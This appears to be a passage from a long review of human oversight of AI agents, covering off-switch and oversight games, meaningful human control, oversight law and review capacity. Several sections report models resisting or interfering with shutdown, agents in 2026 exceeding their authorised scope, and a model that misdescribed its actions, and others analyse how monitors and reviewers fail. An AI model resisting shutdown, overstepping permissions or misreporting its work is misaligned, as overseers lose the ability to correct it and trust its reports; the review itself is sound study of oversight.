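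The 2018 review describes this as a debate about whether disobedience is a feature or a bug. The two sides disagree less than that suggests, because Milli and colleagues also find that a missing consideration makes an AI too disobedient. They propose improving the AI's picture of the person, while Carey proposes relying on that picture less. Programmers can't add a consideration they don't know is missing, so a richer picture can't be the whole answer. Carey's approach seems safer for the refunds system, where stopping usually causes only a delay, but the case for disobedience is stronger in the car with the toddler.

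### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. It finds that the AI should still sometimes avoid correction, even when the person is perfectly rational and the AI wants exactly what the person wants.

In their main example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether its code is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

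| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code the AI has. On version 1.0, approving is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, approving is worth +2 on average, so the user approves. The average payoff over the four combinations is 1.

They get 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is modern. Legacy code can do little damage, so running it is worth the risk. The user can also infer from a request for approval that the code is modern.

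If the AI told the user which code it has, the user could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can share everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But if it can share only part of this, giving it room for more messages sometimes makes it defer less. Giving the user more information can have the same effect. In a version with three operating systems, the AI waits less often when the user can see the full version number than when they can see only the first digit. The extra information makes a better combination of choices possible, but one that requires the AI to act alone in some cases.

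These results matter for long tasks, where an agent may write far more than anyone reads. The refund agent can put every relevant fact in its report, but if the engineer reads only the first page, they are again in a game where each knows something the other doesn't.

Garber and colleagues also show that an AI with all of the person's information never needs to wait, so in these models the AI has a reason to consult the engineer only while the engineer has information it lacks. The engineer may already know less about the code than the agents do, but probably still knows more about which customers the shop must not upset.

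In these examples, the AI avoids correction only because doing so gets the person a better result. Garber and colleagues argue that the person may still have reason to object, since the payoff in a model may not include everything people care about. A user might mind software running without permission even when it works. They also leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice, and their game has only one round and assumes that asking is free.

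### Deference that does not rely on uncertainty

Some researchers want AI systems to accept correction no matter how confident the systems are. According to Overman and Bayati, Nayebi's approach does this with a strict order of priorities, in which no amount of success at a lower priority makes up for failure at a higher one. If accepting correction ranks above finishing the task, the agent stops when the engineer tells it to, whether its confidence is 0.7 or 0.99. The drawback is that it also stops when the engineer is wrong.

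Developers might also train for deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which developers reward an AI for deferring and penalise it for avoiding shutdown. This could plausibly make deference a stable habit that doesn't depend on the AI calculating whether a person's judgment is worth having.

The evidence for this is mixed at best. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues (2023) used questionnaires and found that language models with more training on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. That training rewarded answers people liked, not deference in particular, so the result tests Christiano's idea only indirectly. In later experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), some models with tool access interfered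 with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, ask when an AI can safely consult people less. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and at the same moment the person either trusts it or oversees it:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
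| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The person can change the action or stop the agent |

The person can correct the agent only if the agent asks, so an engineer watching it work could not step in uninvited. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent work in which overriding the agent by force is impractical or impossible.

The main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting at one step, while the person behaves as before. Under two conditions, if this added autonomy leaves the agent at least as well off, it also leaves the person at least as well off.

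The first condition is that the two are playing what mathematicians call a potential game. Such a game has a shared score, Φ. When one player changes its behaviour and the other does not, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's own value does. The two values then have this form:

agent's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the person's behaviour

person's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour

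The other condition, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that the person's separate part does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking. This rules out any benefit to the person from being asked that is not already included in Φ.

The person's behaviour stays the same, so the agent's separate part does too. Therefore, if the agent does at least as well as before, Φ cannot have fallen. By the ask-burden assumption, the person's separate part has not fallen either, so neither has the person's total value.

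#### The two conditions in the refunds team

The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same score. For example, the shop could use the values from Overman and Bayati's simulation, subtracting 50 for every unsafe change, 0.1 each time the agent asks, and 0.1 each time the engineer oversees. If the engineer always oversees and catches every unsafe change, the agent scores better by asking whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 500. Below that, it acts, which also spares the engineer an unnecessary question.

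Suppose the shop instead rewards the agent for finishing tasks. If the agent doesn't ask about a change, it finishes sooner and gains 2. The engineer saves 1 in reading time but can expect to lose 6 to faulty refunds, for a net loss of 5. The agent gains while the engineer loses, so at least one of the two conditions must have failed.

The ask-burden assumption can fail even when everyone means well. Answering questions about routine changes keeps the engineer in practice for when something breaks. If each question only lowers the shared score, the agent will learn to stop asking about routine changes. The score will then rise while the engineer gradually loses that practice. The shop could add points for practice, but it would have to decide how many.

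The list of unsafe actions is another weak point. If nobody listed paying a customer twice as unsafe, an agent that did it without asking would improve the shared score. The theorem would still be true, but its "person's value" would no longer be what the engineer cares about.

Real players will seldom share a score exactly, so Overman and Bayati also prove a looser result. Suppose each player's private interests add or subtract at most *κ* at each step. When the agent benefits from acting instead of asking, the person can then lose no more than

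4*κ*/(1 − *γ*)

Here *γ* is how much the next step counts compared with the present one. If *γ* is 0.99, the limit is 400*κ*, so with private interests worth up to £1 a step, the loss could be as much as £400. The actual loss may be far smaller, but a limit this high would not reassure many shops.

Overman and Bayati's experiments are more encouraging. In one, a simulated robot had learned a route that later filled with lava. Its overseer could recognise the lava but did not know where the robot was going, and picked a safe move at random. The robot learned to ask the overseer when it was near lava, and reached its goal without touching the lava. An engineer who can recognise danger might therefore still protect the shop despite understanding less than the agents.

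Overman and Bayati also tested language models on tasks with unclear instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and only 3.9% of the safe ones. However, the overseer was another language model, which learned to oversee almost every risky point. A person who has just approved fifty harmless requests may do much worse. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people for later work.

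### Agents that went beyond their scope in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents went beyond their authorised scope in an incident that targeted Hugging Face, a platform used by AI developers. OpenAI said more than 1,000 agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

In September, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests, the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back and did not always describe its actions accurately.

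These cases can look like the off-switch game in practice, with agents too confident to wait, and one finding about the earlier GPT-6 Astra resembles it. According to Eastern Eye, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because it believed the action was harmless. The institute ran these tests in simulation, without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model's awareness of this could have affected its behaviour.

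But the models describe an agent that pursues a person's goals, estimates how likely it is to be wrong, and compares its own judgment with the person's. Nobody has shown that these agents do any of that. An agent could also exceed its scope because its training rewarded finishing tasks, or because it misunderstood its limits or lost track of them during a long job. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authority, which fits the training explanation at least as well as it fits the models. The Qwen study similarly notes that a model's choice to keep running in a shutdown test does not show a motive to preserve itself.

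The incidents cannot refute the models either. The theorems follow from their assumptions, so an agent that ignores a limit shows at most that the assumptions did not hold for that agent. Nor does an agent that always stops when told to confirm the models, since it may have learned to do so in training. A better test would vary the agent's confidence, or how reliable its supervisor seems, and measure whether the agent asks less often when the off-switch game predicts it should.

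## What makes human control meaningful, and what it costs

An engineer who can stop an agent at any time still has little control if they never know when to stop it. Many researchers and lawmakers therefore want human control to be "meaningful", but they disagree about what that requires.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. Critics feared that these weapons would mistake civilians for soldiers and that nobody would be held responsible for the resulting crimes. Some also thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies. Putting a person in the loop did not settle these worries because, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human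 control* points out, someone supervising a system that works far faster than people can may have no real effect on it.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its definition on a theory of moral responsibility. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia of open spaces may recognize that they should help someone lying in the street and still be unable to go out. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

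Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of how people decide. They derive from this view two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds reliably to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, including in cases nobody has tested. One program seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A refund agent could have the same fault if all of last year's fraud came from new accounts. It would block fraud from new accounts very well but miss a false claim from a long-standing customer.

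Tracing means that at least one person who designed or used the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be deciding anything when those effects occur. A drunk driver may be in no state to choose well just before a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive.

The same person needs to understand both a system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the military will decide when to use it, while the officers accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Then nobody is in a position to prevent a disaster.

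### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead of the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer can do this only with four things:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that isn't connected to anything is only a "pseudo-option".
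- **Knowledge.** The overseer knows enough about the risk, and about which action would avert it. Sterz and colleagues call this "epistemic access", and it does not have to be complete.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may find the job so dull that their mind wanders, however hard they try.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could use the override to reject the black applicants it ranked highly.

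Causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so on this account an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the work. An admissions officer may need only the ability to disregard a recommendation, while someone working beside a factory robot needs a way to stop it immediately.

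Employers can influence all four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies them to job design and suggests that people who find the work satisfying are more likely to want to do it well.

### An official, a commander and a doctor

Three cases show how the two accounts differ. A welfare official receives 200 recommendations a day from a program that assesses benefit claims, and signs them all without reading them. A military commander deploys an autonomous weapon with limits on where, when and what it may attack, but does not approve individual attacks. A doctor is allowed to override a diagnostic program, but her hospital counts each override against her at her annual review.

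| Case | Is the system under meaningful human control? (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Is this person an effective overseer? (Sterz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Possibly, if someone else understands the program and accepts responsibility for it | No, for lack of knowledge |
| Commander | Possibly, if the weapon responds to the right reasons and the commander understands its limits | Before launch, but afterwards only with a working way to recall it |
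| Doctor | Depends on whose reasons the program has to follow | Less than she would be without the penalty |

If the official's program followed the benefit rules, and a senior manager understood its limits and accepted responsibility for it, the system would be under meaningful human control, but the official's signature would contribute nothing. The way to make the official effective depends on why they don't read the claims. An official who has only two minutes for each claim needs more time rather than more training, but extra time won't help if the official doesn't care.

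The commander's case divides experts on the law of war. Some insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think proper planning is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group in principle, since control does not require someone to be present at the last moment. But they doubt that commanders can in practice judge everything they would need to, such as whether the weapon can operate lawfully in that particular place, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether staff could switch it off in time. They also thought that the weapons of 2018 could not distinguish civilians who were taking part in the fighting from those who were not. If a school bus drove into the area after radio contact had failed, the commander could no longer affect what happened.

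The doctor's override works, so Sterz and colleagues would probably count it as a real option, though an unattractive one. They warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may accept a wrong answer if they think the override will be hard to justify. This gives the doctor a reason to protect her career as well as her patient. If the hospital dismissed anyone who overrode the program, she might not be fully responsible for accepting a wrong diagnosis, because Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats as an excuse. A clearer screen or a better explanation from the program would not solve this, because the hospital's review causes the problem.

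The program may also track the wrong reasons. If the hospital wants fewer tests and the patient wants certainty, a program that follows the hospital's wishes is still responding to human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the question of whose reasons are relevant to a separate moral argument.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command", using the commander as their model. Many Western armed forces already practise mission command, in which the commander states the purpose, the limits and the events that require a report, and leaves the method to the subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines, because constant human supervision would lose the speed that makes autonomous systems useful.

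In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes, which trade speed against the risk of being seen by the enemy. The commander picks the middle one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves when the news arrives, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

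Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as disciplined initiative, and a good human driver would probably have done the same. But the commander's approval changed nothing, because the vehicle was already on its way. Whether it was right to go depends on why the limit was 5%. Exceeding it to save a life was sensible if the number was a rough guess, but if friendly artillery was due to shell the road shortly after the expected arrival time, the detour could have killed the soldier. The vehicle could distinguish these cases only if the commander had explained the limit or said it was absolute.

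Part of the disagreement is over what "control" means. Hepworth and colleagues describe it as direct supervision by an operator who can intervene, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone who planned properly beforehand can be in control. If an engineer tells the refund agents to pay within two days, keep fraud below a weekly limit and ask before they touch the payments code, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call that control, while Hepworth and colleagues would call it command.

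They differ more over responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues want to hold the military unit as a whole accountable, through its rules, training and chain of command. They argue that human decisions always lead up to the use of such a system, so there is no real gap in responsibility. But each person making those decisions may have understood only part of the system, as with the programmers and the officers. Requiring at least one person to understand the system and answer for it seems safer, even if the unit shares the blame.

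Ordinary users of agents don't agree about control either. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied 698 discussion threads from two Reddit communities. In the community about OpenClaw, software for running AI agents on one's own computer, control meant permissions, spending limits and ways to undo mistakes. In the community about Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people mostly watch, control had more to do with trust, such as whether a post really came from an agent and who was responsible for its content.

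These findings cover only a short period, since both communities became active about a week before the data ended, and they rely on a single analyst who matched topics to themes. The evidence is also stronger for OpenClaw, where about 55% of threads fell under human control. In the Moltbook community, 79% fell under reliability and the risk of failure, so the emphasis on trust comes mainly from a closer reading of its topics. Still, the two meanings could lead to different demands, since a stop button would not help someone who wants to know whether they are talking to a person.

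### The moral crumple zone

When the welfare program wrongly cuts off a disabled claimant, the official's signature is on the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it.

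The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility explain why this is unfair. An official who had two minutes for each claim lacked the knowledge to catch the error and is therefore not morally responsible for it, whatever the paperwork shows. The engineer who receives 24 code changes an hour is in a similar position.

People in such jobs may sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those who had one. That reaction is reasonable, but it should worry an organisation that relies on its overseers to care about the result.

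Blaming the nearest person may not work in court either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. A court that applies this standard could acquit the official, and then nobody would answer for the harm. Compensation is easier to obtain because some liability rules require only a fairly simple causal link. A law could require the welfare office to pay the claimant even if nobody is found at fault.

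### Laws that require human oversight

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others require that officials be able to use their own discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight.

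A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to get around, because an agency can add a person who only signs off on the system's decisions. Some laws also give people a right to human review after a decision, but someone who has already lost a benefit has to know about the right and have the time and money to use it.

Giving officials discretion doesn't mean they will use it well. Green cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and jailed them instead. They also often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police officers in London made the opposite mistake and trusted a facial recognition system too much. They judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

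Policies that require meaningful oversight usually call for an overseer who can override the system, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Green finds that these measures either seldom improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

Some guidance also treats officials who nearly always agree with a program as rubber stamps. This makes less sense as programs improve. If a program is right about 990 claims in 1,000, an official who had to disagree with 50 of them to prove they were paying attention would reject at least 40 correct recommendations.

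Green's other criticism is that these policies make bad systems look safe. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that judges kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change sentences, and needs a better safeguard than a warning if it does change them. The policies also shift responsibility from the leaders who bought the program to the staff who work with it.

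Green would require agencies to show that the program suits the decision, and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose, before the public approves its use. Putting the burden of proof on agencies is sensible, but the evidence only partly supports his claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Staff who used a child-welfare program in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors, as Green acknowledges, and some of the clinicians in the seven diagnostic studies improved on an AI system. Still, a law that assumes people will oversee algorithms well has little evidence behind it. The paid testers in 2026 let most dangerous commands through, which gives no reason to think that agents have made oversight easier.

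#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes oversight a design requirement for the systems it classifies as high-risk. Sterz and colleagues analysed the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024. Under Article 14, a provider must build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively and so prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

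- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

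Of the four conditions, the text covers causal power and knowledge well, although it does not mention understanding what goes into the system. It has little on fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues also find the list uneven, because an inspector can test a stop button by pressing it but cannot easily check that somebody "properly" understands a system. Courts and standards bodies will have to decide how much understanding is enough. The provision on automation bias may achieve the least, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check.

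A provider could satisfy Article 14 and still sell the program to an office where the official signs everything unread. The doctor's program has an override, so its design might pass too. Article 26 is more likely to help, because a hospital that punishes overrides is arguably not giving its doctors authority or support. The commander's case is outside this comparison because it concerns military use.

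### Whether people should keep the last word

All this effort makes sense only if, as the fourth premise states, futures go better when people make the decisions. The main argument against this premise is that when an AI system is more accurate than a person, giving the person the last word can add mistakes. It did so in four of the seven diagnostic studies, and in a hospital some of these mistakes kill people. Anyone who insists on human control there should be able to justify it to the families of patients who die as a result.

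Aviation has partly accepted this argument. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe collision-avoidance systems that make an aircraft swerve when another comes too close. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system but may override it, for instance when the other pilot is obviously ignoring their own system. The pilot nominally has final authority but is expected to use it very rarely.

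Supporters of human control have three main replies, which rest on goals, shared failures and legitimacy.

#### Goals without a right answer

An AI system can make fewer mistakes only where there is a right answer. Nobody disputes that two aircraft should not collide. But a welfare office has to choose between paying quickly, which lets some false claims through, and checking carefully, which leaves some hungry people waiting. Green points out that officials in such offices must treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to individual circumstances, and that there is no objective way to balance the two.

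People often change their minds while they argue about a choice, so an AI system that acted on its forecast of what the public wants would decide before they had the argument. The public should therefore make the choice, although that doesn't guarantee they will choose well. A good government would still look at the forecast, which may well be more accurate than any minister's.

#### Failures shared by many copies

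Doctors make different mistakes on different days, but a thousand hospitals using copies of the same model can all make the same mistake at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. An AI system that performs well on average could therefore still be dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows the extent to which this reply holds. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have 100 difficult cases a day. Doctors get 5% of them wrong and the AI normally gets 1% wrong, but on one day in 1,000, a faulty update makes the AI wrong in half of all cases.

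| Who decides | Wrong decisions on a normal day | Wrong decisions on the day of the faulty update | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| AI | 1,000 | 50,000 | about 1,050 |

The AI is still far better on average. The faulty updates would have to happen on about one day in 12 before the doctors matched it. So shared failures are not a good reason to let doctors overrule the AI in every case.

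The wrong decisions caused by a faulty update are a good reason to keep the power to stop the AI. If staff noticed the fault within an hour and went back to deciding for themselves, the AI would have made only about 2,100 wrong decisions. This assumes that staff still know how to do the work and that they would notice the fault, which is likely when half the answers are wrong but much less likely when an update adds a small error in one direction. A good average also doesn't justify risking harms so large that nobody gets a second try. For example, giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons would be a terrible idea even if it could be right for 50 years.

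#### Legitimacy and responsibility

The last reply is that some decisions need a person even if a machine would decide more accurately. Someone who loses their home or their liberty is entitled to hear the reasons from a person who can be persuaded by their response and who can lose their job for deciding wrongly. Green adds that people often get no notice of automated decisions and have no practical way to challenge them, and that many people find such decisions less fair and less trustworthy.

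Parts of this could change. An agency can give notice and allow appeals whether a person or a machine makes the first decision, and people may come to trust machines that have treated them well. A minister can answer for the rules a program follows without personally deciding any claim, just as ministers already answer for thousands of officials they have never met. It seems harder to replace a person whom the public can question and remove.

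The replies give much stronger reasons for people to set goals, write rules and stop systems than for a person to make the final decision in every case that has a clear right answer. But these kinds of control depend on each other, because people who never decide individual claims may lose the skill they need to judge the rules.

### Whose control it is

"People" in the fourth premise could mean everyone or just one general. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that meaningful human control can serve bad ends. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot follow the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it and is plainly to blame for the result, so the weapon is under meaningful human control throughout the unlawful attack.

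A dictator with an obedient AI could likewise have causal power, knowledge and self-control. Only the condition that a controller's intentions fit their role would exclude the dictator, and someone else must decide what that role requires. Methods that make an agent reliably accept correction do not solve this problem and could make it worse, because an agent that always defers to its operator will also defer to a bad one.

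One response is to specify which people count for which decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a driverless car should follow the traffic rules society has made through its public authorities, rather than its driver's interpretation of them. On the same principle, an engineer could choose the refund agents' tools, the shop's owner could decide how much fraud to tolerate, and the legislature could decide what counts as fraud. Nobody would have the final say on everything. This is much closer to how democracies work than having a single human in the loop, and it is probably the only reading that makes the fourth premise believable. It also means that a country could have people in control of every AI system and still have a bad government.

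#### A benevolent AI

Supporters of a benevolent AI can also point to the danger of bad human control, which is a better argument than speed. People in charge have started wars, let famines happen and enslaved people, and more capable tools would let them do so on a larger scale. An AI that cared about everyone would refuse to help. On this view, the fourth premise is false, and insisting on human control protects the powerful.

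Nobody can yet confirm that an AI system has good values, since one with bad values might behave just as well until it no longer needed anyone's approval. People could hand over some decisions for a trial period, which would not permanently disempower them as long as they could still replace the system.

A supporter could object that whoever holds the power to end the trial might be the sort of person the AI was meant to protect everyone from. That is a real drawback of keeping the arrangement reversible. But a wrong choice that people can reverse still seems better than one they can't, at least until there is a way to test what the AI would do with power it could not lose.

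#### A say for AI partners

The other challenge is that the premise leaves out the AI's possible interests. Meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, requires the system to follow human reasons. If AI systems could suffer or have interests of their own, we would need to justify counting only human reasons. People have often been wrongly sure that some group's interests did not matter. Zeng and colleagues propose a shared society in which people and AI shape values together, which is one attempt to allow for AI interests.

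Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests, and what a system says about this is weak evidence, because developers can train it to claim interests or to deny them. Giving AI systems a vote would also raise problems that no human group has posed, because a company could run a million copies of a model overnight and train them all to support the company's preferred policy.

But having interests that count is different from having the power to decide. Children cannot vote, but the law still protects them from their parents. If there were strong evidence that AI systems can suffer, governments could limit what people may do to these systems without giving the systems control over anyone else. The refund agents might then have some protection against cruel treatment, while the shop would still decide how long customers wait for their money.

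## Ways to keep people in control of joint teams

The shop's people can decide how long customers wait only if they can direct, check and stop the agents that pay those customers. Developers designed most of the methods for doing this when AI still needed a lot of help. Each method must also work when the AI is the stronger partner, which is a harder test.

### Dividing the work and planning together

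A team can agree on the plan and who does what before the work starts. Teams that divided the work did better in the meta-analyses, though perhaps because experimenters divided it on tasks that suited division.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, base the AI's role on a task's risk and complexity. AI works alone on simple, low-risk tasks and alongside people on harder ones. When a decision is both risky and complex, a person leads and the AI argues against them. At the shop, an agent could update the documentation alone, but the engineer would write the new fraud rule and the agent would look for flaws in it. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a healthcare study by Dai and Singh that warns against using AI in every uncertain case. In that study, AI worked best as a first screen for low-risk patients and a second opinion for high-risk ones. For patients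 in between, where uncertainty was greatest, it was sometimes better to leave AI out.

In Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI, the user and a lead agent plan together. The lead agent turns a request into a list of steps in plain English, and the agents don't start work until the user accepts the list. The user can edit any step, for example by changing where to buy a laptop charger from Amazon to the manufacturer's own site. During the work, the user can also pause the agents and take over the browser.

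Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, tested the system on 162 questions that require web searches, files or code. Another language model played the user:

| Simulated user | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| A more capable model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| An equally capable model with notes on how to solve each question | 51.9% | 10% |

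The user with better information helped more than the user with better reasoning. This is encouraging for people working with a stronger AI, who may still know things it doesn't. But the notes contained a person's plan for solving the question, which few real users would have. The simulated user also supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions because the agents had not produced one.

Twelve people then tried Magentic-UI. They often edited the plan to add their own preferences, but the agents sometimes ignored changes made during the work. One participant noticed that the agents were looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site but decided to trust the answer.

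The agents in that study used models from 2024 and 2025. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer agent that had to write difficult tests for other AI research agents. Lower scores meant a test was harder and therefore more useful. When a person gave the agent one sentence of direction, another copy of the same model scored 84.4 out of 100 on the resulting test. With a detailed specification and a chosen set of sources, the score fell to 43.5. After the agent stopped making progress on a different test, three specific instructions lowered the score to 64.2, compared with 88.1 without them.

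Each score comes from only ten tasks, and some of the improvement may be due to the sources rather than the specification. Still, the results suggest that a capable agent benefits from specific direction but gets little from a general statement of intent. For example, it helps if an engineer tells the agents that a certain bank rejects payments on public holidays, but waiting for an engineer who can only approve the plan in general terms adds an hour's delay. Joint planning therefore stays useful longest for goals and preferences, because the person is the source of that information.

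### Reviewing plans and risky steps

People can also save their attention for plans and for actions that could do serious or irreversible damage. The number of reviewers a firm needs is

agents × requests per agent per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review / 60

For 50 agents that each make 20 requests an hour, with two minutes per review, reviewing everything takes

50 × 20 × 2 / 60 ≈ 33 people

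Reviewing only the riskiest 5% takes 1.7 people, so two could do it, but each would spend 50 minutes of every hour reading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a firm needs to know how many cases a percentage will send to people before it can treat that percentage as a policy. If the firm doubled its number of agents, reviewing the riskiest 5% would be twice as much work for the same two people.

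Everything then depends on how the firm judges risk. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 requests in an hour are harmful, and the two reviewers stop 80% of the harmful ones they see:

| Harmful requests among the 5% reviewed | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 7.2 |
| 5 of 10 | 4 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.8 |

If 33 people read everything but caught harmful requests only as often as Anthropic's paid testers did, they would stop 1.4 of the ten harmful requests on average. Two careful reviewers would do better than that as long as the risk rating flagged at least two of the ten. If it flagged fewer, the shop would still save 31 salaries but would lose most of its protection.

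#### How systems judge risk

The simplest ratings depend on the type of action. In Magentic-UI, developers mark each type as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that sorts actions by where they take place. By default, agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. One reason is that an agent able to edit its own settings could change what it has to ask about.

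*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers of safeguards in OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator. Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused the riskiest tasks.

Actions that no simple rule covers are much harder to rate. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and had a language model rate them while playing three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. An automated rating could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly every safe one for review as well.

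Turan also simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When this reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the system sent 64% of actions for review. More review therefore made the simulated system less safe. This result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan has not measured how quickly real reviewers tire.

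#### What developers do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a secret file, without looking closely. So did 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

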